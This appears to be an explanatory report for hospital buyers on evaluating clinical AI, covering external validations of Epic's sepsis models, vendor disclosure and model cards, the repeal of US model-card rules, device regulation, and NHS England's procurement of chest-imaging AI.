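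Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with the two from Michigan and calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.65. The Michigan studies covered overlapping periods, so the analysis probably counts some stays twice, but this can't have made much difference with nine other hospitals in the pool. The review also found that Epic's deterioration index, which warns that a patient may die or need intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own. Epic's end-of-life model had 0.76 in outside tests, compared with 0.89 in Epic's own. Because the gap differed between models, a hospital could not have judged one of Epic's claims by the accuracy of another.

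The pooled figure leaves out Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, which does not report an AUROC. The study covers 145,885 visits to two public hospitals in Houston during 2023. The alert appeared when a clinician opened the chart of a patient who had scored 6 or more, which happened in 7,183 visits. In 550 of those visits, sepsis followed within six hours, the window Epic recommends, for a PPV of 7.6%.

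Ostermayer and colleagues report a sensitivity of 14.7% for the same window. Their calculation counts another 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis as not having sepsis, because the timing fell outside the six hours. If those patients are counted as cases, the alert gave timely warning in 550 of 5,433 cases, or about 10%. Over the full hospital stay, the PPV rises to 31%, but half of the alerts in patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

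Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that fired at random, which had a specificity of 95.5%, compared with 95.3% for Epic's model. Any alert that fires rarely will have high specificity when few patients have the condition. The study's design may even have favored Epic's model, because staff could see its alerts, which could have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis required.

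### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic released version 2, a gradient-boosted tree model, in November 2022. This type of model is a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. For example, a tree can learn that a fast heart rate matters more in a patient with a fever, which a weighted sum cannot do unless its developers add the combination by hand. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic started with 900 candidate variables and kept 66.

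Epic also replaced billing codes with the Sepsis-3 definition and allowed hospitals to retrain the model on their own patients. Epic sets the model's structure and inputs, while the hospital matches each input to its own records and supplies past cases. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Wong and colleagues write that the new version addressed earlier concerns about method. They list the use of antibiotics as an input among the likely reasons for version 1's poor performance. But version 2's inputs still include medication administration, according to Dutta and colleagues, so a buyer would need to ask Epic which drugs the model uses.

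Epic's accuracy claim for version 2 is hard to establish because two papers report it differently. Wong and colleagues give an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for three health systems, citing a video meeting with two people from Epic in February 2025. Dutta and colleagues give 0.84 to 0.88, also for three health systems, and note that full details of the model's development are available to Epic's customers.

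### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each retrained it on local data. They set a separate threshold at each system so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
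|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded by the first-hour rule | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

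This time the results supported Epic's claim, with the new version's AUROC just below the claimed range at Michigan, within it in Oregon and above it at the other two systems. Version 1, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. Its performance fell only slightly when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate blood test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. For patients it correctly flagged, the median warning time before they met the sepsis criteria ranged from about 2 hours at Emory to 10 in Oregon.

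The high AUROC figures leave out some sepsis patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count was available, because the scores vary too much without one. The study therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so flagging 60% of the remaining cases means flagging only 42% of the total. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that an alert would have added nothing, but a hospital still needs another way to find them.

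The thresholds also matter to a buyer. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for the initial evaluation at the hospitals Tuttle and colleagues studied. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 flagged 60% of the analysed cases, so a threshold of 25 would have missed more than 40% of them. At Emory, a threshold of 25 would have flagged more than 60% but raised more false alerts than the table shows.

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, at 0.92, but its alerts were less reliable than those at Oregon, which had an AUROC of 0.85. The PPV was 20% at MetroHealth and 26% at Oregon, largely because sepsis was more than three times as common at Oregon. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting sepsis already present when patients arrive than sepsis that develops during a long, complicated stay. That would favour Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department.

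The study could have overstated version 2's performance because staff could see its alerts. An alert may have prompted a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so a patient without sepsis could have been counted as a case. The effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, and all four systems had already been using version 1's alerts.

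### Tests with the alerts hidden

Mass General Brigham avoided this problem by running version 2 with its scores hidden from staff while it considered using the model. The AUROC of 0.89 that Dutta and colleagues found across all visits was for Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model. It was 0.94 under the definition for federal quality reporting and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. At 60% sensitivity, the PPV was 20%, the top of the range Epic had reported.

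The model performed worse for patients admitted through the emergency department, with an AUROC of 0.75. A threshold of 18 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity for this group. It would have flagged 69% of sepsis cases, but also more than a third of all patients in the group, and four in five flagged patients did not have sepsis. Raising the threshold could not solve this, because the PPV never exceeded 50%, even at scores few patients reached. Dutta and colleagues' decision curves showed a net benefit only at low risk thresholds, where a hospital would accept many false alerts.

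Their check for label leakage had mixed results. The AUROC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when they used only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, although in their discussion they report no significant loss before clinicians recognised sepsis. The drop may have little to do with leakage. A measure of precision that tends to rise with the share of cases went up in the same analysis, so the patients may have been a sicker and more uniform group. Wong and colleagues found much smaller losses before lactate orders, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.90. Together, the studies suggest that version 2 depends far less on clinicians' orders than version 1 did, but a buyer whose doctors order lactate early should check this on its own patients.

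Tuttle and colleagues also ran the model silently, but used the standard version without local training. When they counted each stay once, the AUROC was 0.86, within Epic's range, which suggests that the model can rank patients reasonably well without retraining. At a threshold of 25, it flagged 62% of cases, with a median warning of two hours. It produced about six false alerts for each true one.

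When Tuttle and colleagues judged every prediction separately, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Dutta and colleagues, who also judged each prediction over the next eight hours, found an AUROC of 0.84. Local training may explain some of the difference, but the method probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results, so the tendency of sepsis to begin early in a stay didn't raise the score. This harder test resembles the task of a nurse deciding which of several newly admitted patients to see first.

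Many organisations were still using version 1 in 2025. In May, two and a half years after version 2 was released, Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Neither group explains why. Retraining the model takes work, and a hospital that had never measured version 1's performance on its own patients would have had little reason to switch quickly.

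### Whether sepsis tools improve outcomes

Hospitals buy sepsis models to treat patients sooner and prevent deaths, and Epic defended version 1 by citing such benefits. Healthcare Innovation reported that an Epic spokesperson had told *Wired* that the system had "helped clinicians save thousands of lives", and had pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. In September 2021, Epic (2021) publicised another independent study, in which the model led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes without increasing harmful treatment.

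The second study appears to be a randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues in MetroHealth's emergency department. The trial assigned 598 patients to either usual care or care in which doctors and pharmacists also received the sepsis warning. Patients in the warning group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. This is the best evidence for version 1, but the trial took place in one department, was too small to show whether the alerts prevent deaths, and could not separate the model's contribution from the pharmacists'.

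Other evidence on version 1 is weaker or less favourable. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Cull and colleagues compared periods before and after a hospital introduced the alert and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower afterwards. Dutta and colleagues point out that, because the study identified patients by billing codes, an increase in mild cases could have produced some or all of the improvement.

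Three rival tools came from academic medical centres. Wong and colleagues note that published AUROCs for all three are generally higher than those for version 2. The evidence on patient outcomes is much less consistent.

Boussina and colleagues (2024) ran a before-and-after study of COMPOSER, a deep learning model from the University of California San Diego. They followed 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments over the 705 days before nurses began to receive the model's alerts and the 145 days afterwards. They used the earlier trend to estimate what share of patients would have died without the tool. In-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than that estimate, a relative reduction of 17%, and more patients received the full set of recommended treatments. Other things could also have changed over those years, which included waves of COVID-19, and 145 days is a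 short time in which to measure deaths.

Adams and colleagues (2022) used a different comparison to evaluate TREWS, which was developed at Johns Hopkins University. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all of whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for severity and how the patients presented, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. Because every patient had an alert, the study measures the benefit of a prompt response, not of having the tool. Clinicians may also have responded faster to patients with clear symptoms, who might have done better anyway, and adjustment can remove only recorded differences.

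Published work on Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke University, has concentrated on implementation and accuracy. A 2020 paper by Sendak and colleagues describes how Duke introduced the model into routine care. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested how well it detected sepsis in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*, 2025). Neither paper provides an estimate of deaths prevented comparable to those for COMPOSER and TREWS.

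None of the three therefore has randomised trial evidence as strong as that from the small trial of Epic's version 1, the model with the worst accuracy record. That trial suggests that an alert with mediocre accuracy can still speed up treatment when a pharmacist also receives it, and that buyers can't rank these tools by accuracy alone.

No study has yet shown that version 2 speeds up treatment or saves lives. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure the model's effect on patients. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues hid the scores from staff, so the model could not have affected care in their studies. If hospitals that still run version 1 switch at different times, researchers could look for these benefits by comparing deaths and time to antibiotics between hospitals that have switched and those that have not.

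## The evidence buyers request before they choose

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, advise hospitals to get validation data, bias-testing results and model cards from vendors before choosing one, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). The vendor writes or selects nearly all of this material, so a buyer needs to know how much each document could prove even if everything in it is true.

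### What each document can show

A model card is a short standard summary of a tool's purpose, training data, performance and limits. Vendors complete CHAI's *Applied Model Card* through an online form, and buyers can read the published cards in CHAI's registry. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, likened the card to a nutrition label and intended it for use in procurement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The organization rolling out AI ‘nutrition labels’ for healthcare*. Model cards are harder to verify than nutrition labels, because a laboratory can measure the sugar in a food but a hospital can't check an AUROC from a card. Cards are most useful for ruling products out, because a buyer can see in minutes that a vendor developed its tool for adults, or that the tool needs data the hospital doesn't record.

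A validation report should describe the test in full, including the hospitals and dates, which patients the vendor excluded, what counted as a case, and the number of true and false alerts at a stated threshold. With those counts, a buyer can recalculate the positive predictive value (PPV) for the prevalence among its own patients. Even a thorough report can't show whether the vendor ran other tests with worse results, so it is worth asking for a list of every site where the vendor has tested the tool, with the result at each.

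Peer review means that outside experts have read a study, but they rarely see the data or rerun the analysis. The vendor may have paid for the study or helped write it. Buyers also need to check which version of the product the researchers tested. The MetroHealth trial, for example, tested Epic's first sepsis model, so a hospital that chose the second model based on that trial would be relying on results from an earlier version.

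Subgroup results break performance down by age, sex, race, language or site. They can reveal differences that an overall figure hides, such as the gap in specificity between young and old patients that Tuttle and colleagues found. But subgroups often have too few cases for a precise estimate. If a test includes five cases from one ethnic group and the tool flags four of them, its measured sensitivity for that group is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. The number of cases in each group therefore matters as much as the percentages.

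A vendor's other customers can describe how long installation took, whether the link to the EHR worked and how the vendor behaved when something broke. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition that advises the US government on threats to health care, recommends contacting them to verify a vendor's claims (*Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide*, 2026). But customers are not a reliable source on accuracy unless they have measured it. Many hospitals kept Epic's first sepsis model long after its replacement came out, and some might well have recommended it. The vendor also chooses which customers to offer as references, so a buyer should ask to speak to one that cancelled.

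Security and privacy documents are often the most reliable evidence a vendor supplies, because outsiders have checked some of them. A SOC 2 Type II report, for example, gives an auditor's opinion on whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Liability* explains that American hospitals also need a business associate agreement, which extends federal privacy and security duties to the vendor, before they disclose identifiable patient data to it. None of these documents shows whether the tool gives correct answers. Still, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?*, government buyers often use security certificates as a rough guide to a vendor's quality because no comparable certificate exists for bias or model behaviour. Accreditation schemes for vendors are meant to fill that gap.

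### Two sets of questions for vendors

The Health AI Partnership, a network of health care organisations coordinated from Duke University, published its AI Vendor Disclosure Framework in the journal *NEJM AI*. Buyers can use it for free and adapt it. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* describes the five domains summarised below. The questions in the last column are invented examples for a sepsis model.

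| Domain | What the vendor should disclose | Question a buyer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| System capabilities and intended use | Functions, uses and the people affected | Does the model predict sepsis present on arrival, sepsis that develops later, or both? |
| System performance and compliance | Operational metrics, potential biases, risks and regulatory standing | At your recommended threshold, how many alerts will a 30-bed ward get each day, and how many will be false? |
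| Data stewardship | Security, quality assurance, secondary use and retention of data | Will you use our patients' records to improve products you sell to others? |
| Integration requirements | Technical prerequisites, resources, timelines and total cost of ownership | Who will match our laboratory codes to the model's inputs, and how long did that take at your last three sites? |
| Lifecycle management | Support, monitoring and maintenance after launch | How much notice will we get before you change the model? |

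Mark Sendak, who helped develop the framework and introduce Sepsis Watch at Duke, disagrees with Anderson about model cards. He considers them great for frontline clinicians who need a quick synthesis, but insufficient for people deciding what to buy and how to install it. Sendak now runs Vega Health, which aims to curate a marketplace of proven AI tools, so he has a commercial interest in buyers wanting more than a card. But Epic's information sheet for its first sepsis model supports his view, because it gave the AUROC and a hospital still had to ask how Epic had identified cases.

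The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide is much longer, with 101 questions. Seven are for the staff who want the tool, 25 are for any vendor, and 69 are specific to AI. Staff must define the problem, explain why they can't solve it without AI, and provide evidence that the product works. The guide gives peer-reviewed studies, case studies and the vendor's own data as examples, without ranking them. The AI questions cover training data, bias, what happens when the system fails, whether it relies on another company's model, and who is liable for a harmful recommendation.

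A cybersecurity working group wrote the guide, which is stronger on data and security than on accuracy. It includes questions about how the vendor tested the model, which performance metrics it used and what clinical validation it has done. None of the 101 questions covers how the vendor defined a case, how many alerts staff would receive or what share of them would be false, so a hospital could get honest answers to them all and still be unable to estimate its nurses' workload. The American Medical Association's *AI tool evaluation guide* usefully adds the question of whether the tool reflects the buyer's own patients and clinical setting.

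Hospitals can scale the Council's questions to their size and the tool's risk. Small and rural hospitals start with a baseline set, while large ones add more for products that could do serious harm. The risk levels can overlap. The guide's medium-risk examples include decision support in which clinicians make the final decision, and its high-risk examples include predictive models that influence treatment planning. A sepsis alert fits both descriptions, so two hospitals could reasonably give the same product different levels of scrutiny. The guide also recommends assessing tools already in use, including AI features that arrived in software updates.

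### One answer examined

*Disclosure or Marketing?* examines vendors' answers to buyers' questions in 39 completed FactSheets. The FactSheet is a form with 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, gives to AI vendors. Most vendors explained reasonably well what their products were for. But 21 of the 39 FactSheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number. Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time needed to write a report.

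One vendor that did provide a number reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The wording suggests a tool that answers questions, such as a chatbot for residents or staff. The vendor may have reported the figure honestly, but it is of very little use to a buyer.

The vendor didn't describe the test questions. Suppose the tool gets 95% of simple questions right and 50% of complicated ones. On a test with 800 simple questions and 100 complicated ones, it would answer 810 of 900 correctly, or 90%. In an office where half the questions are complicated, it would answer 72.5% correctly.

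The number of questions is missing too. A vendor could report 90% after 45 correct answers out of 50 or after 900 out of 1,000. With 50 questions, the tool's true accuracy on questions of that kind could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. With 1,000, the range narrows to 88% to 92%.

"Response accuracy" is also ambiguous. If the tool declined to answer 20 of 100 questions and got 72 of the other 80 right, its accuracy would be 90% on the questions it answered but 72% on all the questions people asked. The buyer also doesn't know who marked the answers, what they compared them with, which version of the product the vendor tested, or how often staff answer the same questions correctly without the tool. Nor can it tell whether the wrong answers were old telephone numbers or incorrect deadlines for appealing an eviction.

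A usable answer might read as follows, with invented details. In March 2026, version 4.1 received 1,000 questions drawn at random from a year of enquiries to two cities, and declined to answer 60. Two city employees compared the other 940 answers with the published rules and marked 846 correct, 66 incomplete and 28 wrong. Nine of the wrong answers could have caused a resident to lose money or miss a deadline. The accuracy is still 90% of the questions answered, but a buyer could now compare the test with its own enquiries, and a competitor would learn nothing about how the tool works.

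### Why vendors hold back

Vendors told researchers that anything they wrote to a public agency could become public under records laws and reach competitors. They regard their prompts, internal rules of thumb and methods of adapting a model as their main advantage, and worry that rivals could work out a product's design from its documentation. Small firms worry most because they have little legal help.

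These are good reasons for keeping a method secret, but they hardly apply to test results. Even when a result is sensitive, a private hospital, unlike a city bound by records laws, can usually promise to keep it confidential. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists confidentiality of test results and performance metrics among the terms to negotiate, but a hospital that agrees to such a term may be unable to warn other buyers about a poor result.

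Candour can also put a vendor at a disadvantage against its competitors. A vendor that reports 84% on a hard test looks worse than one that reports 90% on an easy test, unless the buyer asks about the tests. Some buyers show little interest in technical detail. One official told the researchers that what mattered was how a product solved the problem, whatever the programming behind it. But one vendor said that sharing more with state and local governments had brought better opportunities.

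*Disclosure or Marketing?* recommends treating a completed form as the start of a conversation and following it with independent audits, pilots or tests. The Coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that it is accurate, so each government is responsible for following up. An answer on a form may not bind the vendor unless the contract repeats it.

### The federal disclosure rule and its repeal

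For about two years, American hospitals could get some of these answers without negotiating for them. A federal rule known as HTI-1 took effect in March 2024, and developers of certified health record software had to comply with its AI provisions from December 31 of that year, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so developers have a strong reason to seek certification. Developers had to show users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool, including its intended use and population, its known risks and limits, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. They also had to apply risk management to these tools, according to Nonalgorithmic.

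The rule had large gaps. It required the attributes only for tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS proposes changes to the health IT certification program* (2026) explains, so it gave little help to a hospital buying a sepsis model from a separate company. It also required disclosure but not testing, so a developer with no external validation could state that the information was unavailable. The government had considered making software indicate clearly when source attributes from other parties were missing, but dropped the idea, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*.

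On December 29, 2025, ONC published a proposal, HTI-5, to remove the source attributes for AI, which it called "model card" requirements. The proposal would also have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. ONC argued that the criteria it wanted to cut or revise were already well established in products, duplicated other rules or impeded innovation, and that removing them would lower costs for developers and health providers. For model cards, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Software developers had long complained about the work of complying with the AI provisions.

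Critics objected that hospitals would lose one of their few protections. Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* describes the requirements as narrow but among the only federal transparency safeguards for health care AI.

ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026, adding the argument that lower barriers would bring in more competitors and so give hospitals more choice. The rule removes 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 originally planned and postpones decisions on information blocking (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, calls the approach significantly scaled back. The rule still removes the model card requirement. The $1.55 billion in savings reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B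 in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) covers the whole rule, not just its AI provisions. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the developers, welcomed several of the changes but didn't mention model cards.

The government's argument about clinical utility is weak when applied to purchasing. ONC proposed to end the requirement less than a year after developers had to comply, which left little time to demonstrate a benefit. Information that nurses never open can also help a committee compare products. The argument about competition is better, but it works only if buyers ask for evidence and reject vendors that don't provide it. EHR developers have already compiled the 31 attributes for their existing tools, and hospitals would benefit from saving copies before the repeal takes effect.

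### What clearance and CE marking establish

Regulatory clearance means that someone outside the company has examined at least part of the evidence. On the usual American route, the FDA decides whether the product is as safe and effective for a stated intended use as one already on the market. It publishes a summary, which often includes the size of the test and the main results. Buyers should compare the intended use with the sales pitch. For example, the FDA has cleared programs that move scans with a suspected brain bleed up the radiologist's reading list. That clearance does not cover diagnosing the bleed or deciding that nobody needs to read the scan. It also doesn't show whether patients do better or how well the program works with the buyer's scanners.

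A CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European Union law. Makers of the lowest-risk medical devices can generally declare this without outside review. For higher classes, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must first assess the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents, including its clinical evaluation. Most of those documents stay confidential, so a European hospital may find less public information about a CE-marked tool than an American hospital finds in an FDA summary. The European hospital should ask the vendor for the clinical evaluation.

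Scribes and administrative tools often face neither kind of review. A vendor may be right that its product needs no clearance, but the buyer may then be the first outsider to examine it.

The EU's AI Act will eventually require providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation and give buyers instructions that include the system's accuracy and known limits. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, European hospitals depend on device law and on the questions they ask vendors.

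Imaging software can carry a CE mark with little published evidence to support it. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 CE-marked products and found none for 64 of them. Only 18 had a study that went beyond technical performance and accuracy to measure effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs. About half of the 237 papers they found were independent of the vendors.

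Antonissen and colleagues repeated the survey in 2025, covering 173 products and papers published up to March 2023. The share of products with any peer-reviewed evidence had risen from 36% to 66%, and the share with evidence beyond accuracy from 18% to 31%. Because the market had grown, about 59 products still had no published evidence, almost as many as before. The share of papers independent of vendors was 45%, slightly lower than in the first survey, though the change could be due to chance. Studies published since early 2023 may have strengthened the evidence. On these figures, a hospital that required a published study could still have chosen from more than 100 imaging products, but one that required evidence of an effect on care or costs would have had to reject about seven in ten.

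## Who chooses, and how tenders are scored

The radiologist who wants an AI tool usually can't authorise the purchase, and the manager who can may not understand performance measures such as AUROC. Large hospitals therefore tend to have several people review the request and the supporting studies, model cards and security reports before anyone signs.

### From request to approval

In a hospital with a full process, staff who want a tool submit an intake form that describes the problem, the product and its users. A coordinator then assigns a risk tier, which determines how much scrutiny the tool gets. A scheduling aid might need only a security check, while a sepsis model goes to a committee of clinicians, data specialists, IT staff and lawyers. The committee can reject the tool, ask for more evidence or score it against competing products. A senior executive approves the spending on any purchase.

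Many hospitals have only parts of this process. Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, interviewed leaders at 13 American academic medical centres. She told the podcast Tradeoffs (2025) that some had a standing committee that reviewed every tool involving machine learning, while at others one person decided. Only four of the 13 described considering equity at all.

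ONC asked hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 who was accountable for evaluating it. The most common answer was a dedicated committee or task force, at 66%, followed by department leaders at 60%. Three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one person or group. Those who share the responsibility may check one another's work, or each may assume that another has done the evaluation.

Interviews in Europe give some reason to suspect the latter. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, although its formal analysis used only the German interviews. Even people directly involved in buying AI found it hard to reconstruct how their hospital had bought it. Legal, security and data protection staff strongly influenced projects, but often nobody was clearly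 accountable for the whole project. Hospitals also left clinicians out of the early stages to protect their time, and some of the resulting products didn't suit everyday work.

Buyers save effort by sorting tools into risk tiers, but they can misjudge where harm will occur. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes a scheduling tool in the EHR at the University of California, San Francisco. It used characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict which patients would miss appointments, then double-booked their slots. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. Clinicians recognised the problem, and the health system instead offered likely absentees flexible times, video visits and help with transport or childcare. A scheme that ranks tools by their influence on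 treatment would probably have put this one in the lowest tier.

### How England bought AI for chest scans

Public buyers have less freedom in how they choose. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 requires public bodies, including those in the National Health Service (NHS), to hold a formal procurement for high-value purchases. Vendors submit bids, called tenders, and the buyer scores them against minimum and desirable criteria. Evans, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) explain in *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* that the buyer can award the contract directly if only one vendor meets the minimum criteria, and that otherwise the highest score wins. Most NHS purchases go through framework agreements, in which a host organisation approves suppliers in advance and sets the terms for later contracts.

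In 2023, NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to 12 regional imaging networks to buy AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. The networks covered 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run general hospitals. Ramsay and colleagues studied ten of the networks. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

Each network assembled a panel that included radiologists, radiographers, chest clinicians and specialists in imaging systems. Expertise in finance and procurement was less consistent. Each network received between four and nine tenders, with a mean of 6.6. Panel members scored the tenders independently and then agreed on a joint score.

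Some members said they lacked confidence in their knowledge of AI and their ability to tell the bids apart. Suppliers had sent large amounts of supporting material, some of it too technical for members, who risked missing important details. Several networks responded by having members score only the criteria in their own field. The bids were also generic. In some, the diagrams of how the tool would connect to the hospital's systems didn't match the systems in the network's specification. Members thought demonstrations on local systems might have helped.

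The difficulty matters because these products are not interchangeable. In 2026, Maiter and colleagues published an independent comparison of commercial tools that look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. According to EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*, the tools agreed very little on which patients to flag. Some detected more tumours than radiologists did, but often with far more false positives. A panel that can't distinguish between two bids may therefore be unknowingly deciding which patients will have follow-up scans.

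Sixteen suppliers bid, and only two won contracts in the ten networks. This agreement between networks is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because members of the scoring panels doubted their own ability to compare bids. The panels were also not fully independent of one another, since the national team supplied specification templates and experienced networks shared example questions. The two suppliers may still have had the best products, as most of the selected tools had the highest quality scores.

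Every panel had to consider equity, but interviewees said this generally didn't change the choice, and some saw it as box-ticking. Independent scoring made more difference, because clinicians at some trusts preferred to stay with a supplier they already worked with. The scores helped limit the influence of those preferences and helped the network choose a tool for all its members.

Queries from unsuccessful suppliers then slowed the contracts. All the networks received them, and they ranged from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign for their trusts. Some appointed a lead trust to negotiate a contract that the others would adopt, while in other networks each trust arranged its own contract. NHS England had expected contracts by November 2023. The three networks that Ramsay and colleagues followed most closely signed in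 March, May and September 2024, four to ten months late. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts were using their tools.

### When a low price beats better evidence

A panel's scoring rule can affect the result as much as its judgement of the bids. In this invented example, a panel scores two bids out of 10 on four criteria. The cheaper bid gets 10 for price, and a bid that costs twice as much gets 5.

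| Criterion | Weight | Bid A (£200,000) | Bid B (£100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical evidence | 40% | 7 | 4 |
| Integration and support | 20% | 7 | 8 |
| Equity | 10% | 7 | 5 |
| Price | 30% | 5 | 10 |
| Weighted total out of 100 | | 64 | 67 |

Bid B wins despite much weaker evidence, because Bid A gains 12 points on evidence but loses 15 on price. If an evidence score of 4 means that only the vendor has tested the tool, and a 7 means that independent researchers have tested it at several hospitals, the buyer has saved £100,000 by choosing a tool that may not work.

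The example also shows how equity can become box-ticking even when panel members take it seriously. At a weight of 10%, Bid A's two-point lead on equity is worth only two points in the total. Bid A would need to lead on equity by more than five points out of ten to win the contract.

Giving evidence more weight helps but doesn't remove the problem. If evidence counts for 50% of the score and price for 20%, Bid A wins 66 to 61, but Bid B could still win by cutting its price below £50,000.

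If the panel sets a minimum score of 5 for evidence, Bid B is excluded whatever its price. The panel should apply the minimum before it scores prices, because every price score depends on the cheapest bid, and if that bid were unacceptable, it would distort the comparison between the others.

Minimum standards have drawbacks too. The difference between a 4 and a 5 can now exclude a bid, which is a problem when members aren't sure how to score evidence. A factual requirement, such as an external validation by people independent of the vendor, is safer. A very demanding minimum may also leave only one bidder, who then has little reason to lower its price.

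The English programme did require suppliers to show that they complied with medical device, data protection and cybersecurity rules before they could join the national framework. All sixteen bidders had met this minimum standard, so it could not help a panel choose between them. Evans and colleagues suggest that frameworks could also hold vendors' clinical evidence and specify the type and scale of benefit that a contract should deliver.

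### What the English tools achieved

The research team published its findings on use and cost in March 2026. In an interview for the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), the researchers said that, where they could measure it, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images found to be highly suspicious for cancer. Departments were more likely to report suspected cancers within 24 hours than less urgent images. That comparison doesn't isolate the AI's effect, because radiologists presumably report suspected cancers faster anyway.

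The number of patients called for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others, and the researchers could not tell why. They classed the tools as cost-effective because overall costs were lower than just before the trusts introduced the AI, and health improved. But the gain in quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with quality of life, was negligible. The saving is also less certain because the trusts reconstructed their implementation costs afterwards, with notable gaps.

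Many trusts were poorly equipped to measure the tools' impact, but this apparently did not affect which sites received money. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt, a risk that buyers could not detect from an accuracy figure or a low price.

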